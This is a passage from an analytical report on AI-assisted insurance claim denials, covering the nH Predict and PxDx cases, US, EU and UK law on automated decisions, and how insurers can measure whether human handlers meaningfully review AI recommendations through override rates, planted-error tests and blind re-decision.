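The Senate investigators obtained figures that insurers do not normally publish. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care hardly moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the overall figure did not show the change. In 2022 CVS also denied post-acute care at about three times its overall rate, and Humana at more than 16 times its own.

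These figures are strong evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about post-acute care, but weaker evidence that nH Predict was the reason. They count requests to approve care before it begins, while Lokken is about insurers ending stays early. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny such requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023. The investigators treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, but the company says naviHealth started in July 2019. If the company is right, naviHealth was already involved while denial rates were low, so its arrival can't by itself explain the later jump.

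The investigators also found that software can increase denials even when it cannot issue them. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff, with clinicians still making each decision on those requests. According to minutes of a committee meeting, staff worked faster and denied more requests because they were "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review".

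That explanation may be correct, in which case the model improved the reviews. But the model may be better at finding reasons to deny than reasons to approve, which could also raise the denial rate. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the extra denials to tell which explanation is right.

### Cigna's PxDx

At Cigna, another large US health insurer, the dispute is about how long doctors spend reviewing claims. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 on a system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for it. Claims that didn't match went to a Cigna doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

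At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even two minutes on each would take 10,000 hours. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple way of matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since the check happens after treatment. A denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

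Cigna's description of the technology may well be accurate, and a doctor might have nothing to add for some mismatches. But then it is more honest to say that a rule denied the claim. A doctor can't exercise medical judgment on an unopened file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature only makes it look as if a doctor reviewed the claim. An insurer that thinks such denials are safe without a doctor could say so in its contracts and defend the rule.

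Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Potter writes that Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that patients overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 0.2% is also the share of denials that patients appeal, then they appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and overturn 180. We can't tell from this how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

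Medicare Advantage as a whole has a similar gap, though a much smaller one. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of these and won more than 80% of the time. That makes about 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals, and leaves about 2.8 million denials unchallenged. Even with the appeal reversal rate, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

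(The appeal rates of 0.2% and 12% are so far apart that they probably count different things. The complaint's figure, as The Hospitalist reports it, is a share of policyholders.)

People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a large bill, or a doctor or relative with time to help. Someone who is seriously ill may die before the appeal ends. Because strong cases are more likely to be appealed, the reversal rate is higher than the error rate of all denials. The effect of a lack of help is less obvious, because it leaves an unknown number of bad denials in place.

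A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the patient may have sent a document that the reviewer never had. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and whose projected stay was 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly afterwards, while staff still had to move her with a hoist. Her family lost two appeals before winning in front of a judge, and by then the bill was almost $40,000.

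A random sample of denials gives a much better answer, because it includes people who never appealed. The Senate report cites federal inspectors who checked a sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests should have been approved. That share is far below 80% or 90%, but if it also applied in 2023, insurers wrongly denied about 416,000 requests that year.

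An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without treating most patients any better. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group said it aimed to make the correct decision early, which would be good. But if an insurer takes more care only with patients who are likely to appeal, regulators who judge it by reversals would reward it for having fewer, even though it still wrongly denies other patients' claims.

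### What the law asks for in the United States

American rules on who may deny a claim are most detailed in health insurance. Federal rules require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay but had to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate investigators object that the agency didn't explain how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the reviewer.

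Several states have passed their own laws, which differ in how much they let AI influence a denial. California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to decide that care isn't medically necessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own history. Texas's SB 815 bars the companies and staff who review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part, though they can still use one for administration and fraud detection. Nebraska's LB 77 is weaker and prohibits only using AI as the sole basis for the denial. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review the denial and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

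Suppose a medical director reads a patient's file, agrees with an estimate of 16.6 days and cites it as one reason among several. That would probably satisfy Nebraska's rule. It would be much harder to defend in Texas if the estimate helped to decide the outcome. In Arizona, the insurer would want a record of what the director thought apart from the estimate. (The example is only an illustration for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state rules on their plans.)

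These state laws cover medical care, so they would not help the owner of the flooded kitchen. Property and motor insurers are more likely to deal with the model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. About half the states have issued it in some form. It states that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It calls for a written programme for managing AI systems but doesn't require a person to review each denial.

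Under the bulletin, human involvement instead affects how strict an insurer's controls need to be. Insurers should match their controls to the risk, considering the possible harm to consumers and how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer that says a handler makes every decision can therefore argue for lighter controls, which gives regulators a good reason to ask for the logs. A sensible start would be to ask insurers, as Imsirovic does, for an example of a person challenging the AI.

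### What the law asks for in Europe and Britain

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies across industries. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay a substantial claim would normally have such an effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for health data.

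Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

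The ruling could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from a supplier. If handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier may be making automated decisions even though a handler signs each refusal letter. A target that kept handlers within 1% of a supplier's prediction would be strong evidence of this. Courts would still have to decide how much reliance on the score is too much when handlers also use other evidence.

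The EU's AI Act adds less for claims. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and mentions automation bias as something overseers need to guard against. But its high-risk list for insurance covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, and leaves out claims handling.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Companies have more freedom than in the EU to automate significant decisions, except where the decision relies on health data or other sensitive information. They have to tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and give them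 a way to contest it and have a human intervene.

A British insurer could therefore let its AI refuse the kitchen claim, as long as it provided those safeguards and handled the claim fairly. It could not avoid the safeguards by claiming that the first handler, who spent 40 seconds on a summary, had made the decision. In earlier guidance, Britain's data protection regulator said reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant facts and have real power to reject it. The second handler's log would be good evidence of all three, unless the handler had a target for agreeing with the AI.

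## What an override rate says about the AI and about its reviewers

An insurer can try to show that its handlers are free to reject the AI's recommendations by counting how often they do. This override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its mistakes handlers correct, and how often they change a recommendation that was right. If handlers change 6% of the recommendations they review, it doesn't follow that the AI is right 94% of the time or that the handlers are checking carefully.

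### What determines the rate

Let e be the AI's error rate on the claims that handlers review. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong recommendations that handlers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Adding the two kinds of override gives:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

After the review, the remaining errors are the AI's mistakes that handlers missed and the new ones they made:

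final error rate = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

The override rate can rise whether handlers are making final decisions better or worse. If they correct the AI's errors on another 1% of all claims, the override rate rises by one percentage point and the final error rate falls by one. If they instead replace correct AI decisions with wrong ones on another 1%, both rates rise by one point.

The formulas are exact only for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay. When the decision is how much to pay, a handler can replace one wrong figure with another. If the right payment for the kitchen is £2,600 and the AI recommends £1,900, a handler who pays £1,200 has replaced a wrong figure with a worse one.

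The table compares three invented firms.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| False override rate (f) | 3% | 3% | 4.6% |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Final error rate | 4.9% | 14.6% | 7.9% |

An override rate alone can't show whether the AI is good or its reviewers are inattentive. For every 10,000 claims at firm A, the AI makes 500 mistakes. Handlers correct 300 of them but make 285 new ones, which leaves 485. Firm B has almost the same override rate, but its AI is much worse and its handlers miss most of the AI's mistakes. At firm C, handlers correct 150 mistakes and make 437 new ones, which leaves 787, compared with 500 if nobody reviewed the claims.

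C's handlers do damage mainly because most recommendations are right, so even a low false override rate produces many errors. Their false override rate is only 1.6 percentage points higher than A's, while their detection rate is 30 points lower, yet each difference adds about 150 errors per 10,000 claims. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

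The override rate is more useful if the insurer has measured e separately, by auditing a random sample of the reviewed claims. Correct overrides can't outnumber all overrides, so d can be at most the override rate divided by e. At firm B that limit is 5.6/15, or 37%, so the firm would know that its handlers miss at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. At firm A the same calculation gives more than 100%, so it doesn't narrow the range of d.

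### When overrides help

Review reduces the number of errors when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. These two terms together account for all overrides, so for yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error are equally serious, review helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The share of overrides that are right, called the override precision, is 51% at firm A, 54% at B and 26% at C.

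B has the highest override precision, although its handlers catch the smallest share of mistakes. Its AI makes so many mistakes that even a poor search finds a fair number. Override precision therefore shows whether the overrides help, but it can't be used to rank the handlers of firms whose AI systems differ in quality.

When wrongful denials and wrongful payments have different costs, the insurer needs a separate threshold for each direction. Let D be the cost of a wrongful denial and W the cost of a wrongful payment. A handler who pays a claim against the AI's advice saves D if the claim is valid and loses W if it isn't. These overrides help when the share that are right is above:

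W/(D + W)

For overrides that turn a proposed payment into a denial, the threshold is D/(D + W). With the earlier costs of £10,000 for a wrongful denial and £1,000 for a wrongful payment, that is about 91%, compared with about 9% for overrides that turn a proposed denial into a payment. If handlers reject 100 proposed denials and are right about 30, they save £300,000 and lose £70,000. If they reject 100 proposed payments and are right about 80, they save £80,000 and lose £200,000, a net loss of £120,000 despite being right far more often.

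These thresholds leave out the cost of the review. Firm A avoids only 15 errors by reviewing 10,000 claims. At £40 a review, it pays £400,000, or about £26,700 for each error avoided.

### How triage changes the rate

Firm A can do much better by choosing which claims its handlers see. Suppose it sends them only the 3,000 claims the AI is least certain about, and those contain 400 of the 500 errors. The table shows the results if handlers have the same detection and false override rates on every claim.

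| | 3,000 least certain | Other 7,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Mistakes handlers correct | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Mistakes handlers create | 78 | 207 | 285 |
| Override rate | 10.6% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Effect of review on errors | 162 fewer | 147 more | 15 fewer |

The override rate on reviewed claims rises from 5.9% to 10.6%, although the model and the handlers are unchanged. The final error rate across all 10,000 claims falls from 4.9% to 3.4%, because handlers no longer override 207 correct recommendations on the easier claims. A manager who looked only at the override rate might wrongly conclude that the AI had got worse. Each error avoided now costs about £740.

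The choice of denominator can hide all this. The handlers make 318 overrides, which is 10.6% of the claims they review but 3.2% of all claims. Depending on which rate it used, an insurer could truthfully say that its override rate had nearly doubled or nearly halved. Override rates can't be compared between firms without knowing which claims went to review, just as fraud clearance rates mean little without some idea of how common fraud is.

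Claims that are hard for the AI may also be hard for handlers. If the detection rate on the 3,000 claims were 50% and the false override rate 10%, handlers would correct 200 mistakes and create 260. The override rate would rise further, to 15.3%, but the review would result in 60 more mistakes overall.

### Better models and readier reviewers

The override rate may barely change when the AI improves. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate, e, is above f/(d + f), which is about 4.8% at firm A. Suppose an update cuts e from 5% to 2% and the handlers review claims as before. The override rate falls only to 4.1%, and about 71% of those overrides are wrong. The final error rate is 3.7%, nearly twice the 2% the firm would get by accepting all the AI's answers.

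Handlers may also catch a smaller share of a better system's mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches made by face-recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting the share that reviewers caught fell by more than half. The remaining pairs presumably looked the most alike. In claims, an AI that has learned to spot every wrong date may leave handlers with only subtle mistakes about cause.

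*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the overseer's job as signal detection. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell good recommendations from bad ones and how readily they act on a doubt. Handlers who act on doubts more readily have a higher d and f, even if their judgment is no better.

The standard version of the theory assumes bell-shaped distributions. Under it, if A's handlers became more reluctant to override and f fell to 1%, d would fall to about 42%. The override rate would drop to 3.1% and the final error rate to 3.8%. If they instead became so suspicious that f rose to 10%, they would catch about 80% of the AI's mistakes, but the final error rate would be 10.5%. By the same theory, B's and C's handlers have similar ability, and C's are mostly just readier to override. The exact figures depend on the assumed distributions, but a manager who tells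 staff to override more may be making a mistake, because this asks for readiness to override rather than a better ability to spot the AI's errors.

### Comparing rates over time and between handlers

A change in the override rate is more informative than its level, provided the routing stays fixed, with the same AI version, the same cut-off and roughly the same mix of claims. If A's rate then drifts from 5.9% to 4.4%, something about the handlers has probably changed, and the insurer has reason to investigate their reviews. The handlers may have become worse at catching mistakes, finding only 30% instead of 60%, or they may have become better at avoiding false overrides, with that rate falling from 3% to 1.4%.

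A claims department's override rate from the first few months can be misleading because handlers' response to the AI may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

Most insurers will change their routing from time to time. They can still get an override rate that is comparable across those changes by always sending handlers a small random sample of claims, whatever the AI's confidence. A new confidence cut-off doesn't affect the override rate on that sample, though a storm or a new AI version still can.

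An insurer that has some idea of the AI's accuracy on each type of claim can also learn from comparing override rates between types. In the *InsClaimBench* tests, Kimi-K2.6 was wrong on 13% of motor claims and 30% of medical ones. Suppose an insurer with similar error rates finds that handlers override 6% of recommendations in both categories. The handlers can be correcting at most 46% of the mistakes on motor claims and 20% of those on medical claims. Medical claims therefore probably need more review time or different reviewers, even though the override rates are equal.

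If the insurer assigns claims to handlers at random, every handler faces the same e on average, so differences between their override rates come from the handlers and from luck. A handler who reviews 200 claims a month at a true rate of 5.9% will usually override 5 to 18 of them, so a monthly ranking of handlers is mostly noise. Equal rates don't prove equal skill either, since bail judges who override an algorithm equally often can differ widely in how well they do it.

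An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. But the number of claims matters. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of finding nothing to change in 20 claims, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance in 100 claims is 61%, so a good handler would usually override nothing.

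Britain's data protection regulator wants insurers and other companies to produce monitoring reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to a law firm's summary, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters because an insurer that flagged agreement alone would push handlers to reject a few good recommendations to avoid being flagged, much as naviHealth's target pushed staff towards agreement.

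### Direction, size and reasons

An override rate combines cases where a handler pays a claim the AI advised denying with cases where a handler denies a claim the AI advised paying. The insurer should at least report the two separately. If handlers overturn 8% of proposed payments and 1% of proposed denials, their review mainly works against customers. That might be justified if the AI approves claims too readily, but it would be hard to describe as a safeguard against wrongful denials.

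The same problem arises with VioGén, which Spanish police use to score a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times article republished by The Star.

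About 8% of the women whom VioGén scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, have reported being harmed again. These rates are disturbing for categories with those names, but they don't show how often officers catch the system's mistakes. Measuring that would require knowing how many women at serious risk started with a low score that an officer then raised. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores, but it covered only deaths, so it leaves out any woman whom an officer protected by disagreeing with a low score.

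An override rate also counts small and large changes equally. A handler who changes £1,900 to £1,910 after finding a missing receipt adds as much to the rate as one who pays £1,900 on a claim the AI had marked for denial. If nine overrides in ten are worth less than £20, a 6% rate is weak evidence of whether handlers question the AI's important decisions. Reporting the typical change in pounds alongside the number of changes would solve most of this problem.

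Recording the reasons for overrides helps to separate problems with the model from cases where the handler had more information. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British regulator, tells organisations to log each override along with the reasons. Suppose one handler overturns the kitchen denial because the AI ignored the plumber's invoice, and another because the plumber explained on the phone that the staining was old. In the first case, the AI misread evidence it had, which developers can try to fix. In the second, it may have reached a sensible conclusion from an incomplete file, and such overrides could continue however good the model becomes.

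Some theory supports paying attention to what the handler knows. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) models a person who caps an algorithm's answer when it seems unreasonable. The cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm gets close to the best answer as its data grow. It can help if the algorithm lacks knowledge of the field, assumes the wrong kind of relationship, or learns from corrupted data. The paper cites a field experiment in which retail merchants who changed a planning system's advice reduced profit overall but increased it on growing products with little sales history. An insurer that judged such overrides only by their combined result would conclude that its staff should stop overriding, and would lose the useful overrides.

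A handler may think of a reason only after overriding the AI. Overrides that cite a document or a call are easy to check, so an insurer with little time could start with those that cite nothing.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure d and f is to test handlers on claims with known answers. The insurer takes closed claims whose correct outcome is well established, attaches wrong recommendations to some and right ones to others, and puts them in the handlers' queues. The share of wrong recommendations that handlers correct estimates d, and the share of right ones they change estimates f. The ICO suggests a similar test, called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

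The software has to block payments and letters on test files. Handlers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. A handler who phones the real plumber about a closed claim will discover the test and waste the plumber's time. Unless a colleague plays the plumber, planted errors measure only how well handlers check the file.

Such tests are more informative than asking handlers how carefully they work, because people can feel thorough and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people programming tasks in which an AI agent's work contained an obvious defect, a silent one or none. It measured separately how thorough people felt they had been, which checks they were observed making, and whether they fixed the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of this kind in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent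 defects. They had run generic checks that were not designed to expose the fault. A handler who opens every document and confirms that the dates match may also be running checks that would not expose the AI's mistake.

It also helps to know how people do on the same cases without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) looked at clinicians' treatment decisions on cases where the AI was wrong. They were right 62% of the time when they worked alone, but only 50% when they saw the AI's answer, which makes their detection rate 50%. Seeing the answer apparently led to about 12 more errors in every 100 cases, and they would probably have got the other 38 wrong anyway. An insurer could try to prevent those 12 errors by asking for a first judgment before the AI's answer appears, but that wouldn't help with the 38. *AI Assistance for Human Review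 of Default Judgments* (2026) made the same comparison for people checking court files on unpaid debts and found a tendency to rely too much on wrong recommendations, though the differences were small.

Planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. Suppose half of an insurer's claims are simple and half involve stained floors. The AI is wrong on 1% of the simple claims and 9% of the stained-floor claims, which averages 5%. Handlers miss 20% of the mistakes on simple claims and 60% of those on stained floors. If the insurer plants equal numbers of errors in each group, handlers will catch 60% of them, and the insurer will expect 2% of claims to contain an AI mistake that handlers miss. But nine in ten of the AI's real mistakes involve stained floors, where handlers miss the most, so they catch only 44% of its mistakes and miss one on 2.8% of claims.

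Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently. Here the ratio is 56/40, or 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the person and the machine fail independently, and a higher one means the reviewer is more likely to miss the machine's errors than the planted ones. He expects the ratio to be higher when people see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

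Measuring the false override rate, f, takes far more test files than measuring d. If handlers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the insurer can be fairly confident that d is between 50% and 70%, which is enough to tell A's handlers from C's. But with 300 correct recommendations, A's handlers would wrongly change about nine and C's about 14, and chance could easily produce that gap. With 3,000, they would wrongly change about 90 and 138, and chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. Few insurers will want to run thousands of test files, so they will usually learn more about f by checking a sample of real overrides.

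### Managers who overrode a hiring test

The best-known study linking override rates to outcomes comes from recruitment and predates today's AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The study has data on about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers from after the firms introduced the test.

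The researchers faced a version of the triage problem, since a manager with few green applicants will hire more yellow ones whatever they think of the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. For example, if three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow hire was chosen over two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%. This isn't the share of recommendations that managers rejected, so it can't be compared with the override rates of the three firms.

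In their theoretical model, as in the formula above, managers make more exceptions when they have information the test doesn't capture, and also when they are biased or mistaken. To find out which mattered more, the researchers measured how long the new workers stayed, because turnover was expensive and the median worker left after 99 days. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6% to 7% sooner.

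High-exception managers might have had weaker green applicants to choose from. To check this, the researchers compared yellow applicants whom managers hired as exceptions with green applicants whom they passed over that month and hired later. The greens stayed about 4% longer, though this estimate is imprecise. Applicants who were passed over for a red one and hired later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hire. In the firms with output data, high-exception managers did not seem to be choosing faster workers either.

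The result suggests that many of these overrides were mistakes, and that the managers who overrode the test most often were not the best informed. It doesn't prove that the firms should have banned overrides. Nobody assigned exception rates to managers at random, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored the test. The researchers also warn that a manager's own knowledge may be more useful in complex work. These managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from bad choices. Claims handlers have the same problem when nobody tells them how an appeal ended.

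### Published override rates

No insurer or insurance regulator appears to publish how often handlers override AI recommendations on claims. The nearest official figures cover AI use, denials and complaints instead. Since October 2025, Maryland has required health insurers to state whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software in each denial they report, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*. *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation by Kwei, a Maryland insurance official, describes a public dashboard of denials and complaints.

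Even perfect reporting under the Maryland rule would miss the overrides that matter most to patients, because when the software points towards denial and a physician approves the care, there is no denial to report. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* page records that a separate bill would have required quarterly reports on insurers' use of AI, but its sponsor withdrew it.

Britain's financial regulator reports the share of claims that insurers accept. One insurance executive told a UK Parliament committee that their company accepted about 70% of home insurance claims. This rate measures how often the insurer pays, so it doesn't show how often handlers override an AI, or whether they use one at all.

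Public services outside insurance have produced a few figures, which vary widely. In Poland, job-centre clerks could reject a computer's decision about which of three groups an unemployed person belonged to. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under one case in 100. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and so departed from them in about 30% of cases.

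Polish clerks rarely overrode the computer's profiling, even though 44% of job centres told the government that it was useless in their daily work. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a decision, so the override rate can't be read as an error rate. If the computer was wrong about even one person in ten, clerks corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes.

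American regulators could soon ask insurers for better figures. The NAIC planned to finish revising its AI questionnaire in autumn 2026. It would be useful for regulators to ask how many proposed payments and proposed denials handlers reviewed, how many of each they changed, and how the insurer chose which claims to send them. With an audited error rate for the same claims, an examiner could then calculate the handlers' highest possible detection rate.

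## Testing whether overrides are correct

An audited error rate puts an upper limit on how many of the AI's mistakes handlers can have caught, but it doesn't show which overrides were right. Checking an override requires knowing the correct decision on that claim, and for many claims nobody ever finds out. If a handler overturns the AI's denial and pays for a kitchen damaged by a leak, the old cabinets are thrown away, and there may never be evidence of whether the leak was sudden and therefore covered. If the handler refuses to pay, the owner may give up. Appeals and investigations provide some answers, but only for claims that somebody chose to contest or investigate.

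An insurer can check an override against another handler's opinion. But handlers often disagree with one another, so the insurer needs to know how much they disagree before it treats any handler's opinion as the correct answer.

### How much handlers disagree

In *Noise*, a book about inconsistent professional judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an experiment at an insurance company, which they call a noise audit. Executives wrote detailed descriptions of five typical cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the exercise was about disagreement. The audit measured disagreement as the difference between two people's estimates for the same case, as a percentage of the average of the two.

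The median difference was 55% between pairs of underwriters and 43% between pairs of adjusters, while most of the executives had expected 10% or less. At 43%, two adjusters whose estimates average £10,000 would put the claim at £7,850 and £12,150.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman recalled a different figure for the adjusters, "like 58 percent". The book's 43% is safer because it comes from a considered written account rather than from memory. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) repeats the 43% but describes it as a difference in payouts. In the book, adjusters estimate what a claim will ultimately cost the company, and that estimate determines how much money the company sets aside and guides the later negotiation, so two customers with the same injury would not necessarily have received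 payments 43% apart.

The audit covered one company and a handful of cases, so 43% isn't an industry-wide figure. It also measures disagreement rather than error, since nobody knew the right figure for any case. Averaging many opinions only partly solves this. Kahneman said in the same interview that he would expect 12 underwriters assessing the same risk to eliminate the noise but leave the bias. If 12 handlers all wrongly treat old staining as proof of seepage, averaging their opinions won't correct the mistake.

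An insurer can run its own version quite cheaply. Suppose 12 handlers each decide the same 20 closed claims, alone and without the AI's recommendation. At £40 a review, the 240 decisions cost £9,600. For amounts, the insurer can use the percentage difference from the book. For pay-or-deny decisions, it can count how often pairs of handlers agree, then allow for agreement by chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

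kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The claims experts who checked *InsClaimBench* agreed on about 91% of yes-or-no judgments, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.8. The same 91% would be less impressive in a department where every handler pays 90% of claims. Two such handlers would agree 82% of the time even if they chose which claims to pay at random, so their kappa would be only 0.5.

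If a claim has a right answer and two handlers disagree about whether to pay it, one of them must be wrong. Two handlers who disagree on 9% of claims therefore have an average error rate of at least 4.5%, and it is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake. If the AI decided claims much as a typical colleague would, handlers who decided independently would also differ from it on about 9% of claims, so an override rate of 6% could come entirely from ordinary differences between handlers.

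### Blind re-decision by senior handlers

The simplest test of an override is to have a senior handler decide the claim again without knowing what the AI or the first handler concluded. The share of overrides that match the senior's decision is an estimate of override precision.

The senior needs all the evidence the first handler gathered. If the handler paid the kitchen claim because of a phone call to the plumber, and the note of the call is missing, a good override will look like a mistake. The insurer should also mix in claims on which the handler accepted the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the seniors will know that every file contains a disagreement, and the insurer will learn nothing about AI mistakes that handlers missed.

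Hiding the first decision can be unpopular because it reveals how often reviewers disagree. *Noise* describes a school admissions office where a second reader rated each application after seeing the first reader's ratings. A psychologist suggested hiding the first ratings. The school replied that it used to do that, but the readers had disagreed so often that it changed the system.

The insurer also needs enough overrides to judge whether they help. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help if more than half are right. The table shows what an insurer would learn from samples of different sizes if 60% of all overrides were right.

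| Overrides judged | Typical 95% range for precision | Chance of showing that precision is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 29% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 52% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 81% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 98% |

It takes about 200 judged overrides to tell with reasonable confidence whether 60% of overrides are correct rather than 50%. If 12 handlers each review 200 claims a month and override 5.9% of them, the department will have 200 overrides in about six weeks. A single handler would need 17 months, so the test is practical for the department but too slow for individuals. If two senior handlers each decide the 200 overrides and 200 accepted recommendations, the 800 reviews cost about £32,000.

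The sample size needed depends on the costs of wrong decisions. With the earlier costs of £10,000 for a wrongful denial and £1,000 for a wrongful payment, overrides that pay a claim against the AI's advice break even at a precision of 9%. About 25 judged overrides would usually be enough to distinguish a precision of 30% from one of 9%.

The seniors' own mistakes pull the estimate towards 50%. If the true precision is P and seniors get a share q of these claims wrong at random, the measured precision is:

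P(1 − q) + (1 − P)q

If the true precision is 60% and seniors are wrong 20% of the time, the insurer would measure a precision of 56%. It would then need about 540 judged overrides to rule out 50%. An error rate of 20% is plausible even for senior staff, because overrides are claims on which the AI and a handler disagreed, so many of them will be hard.

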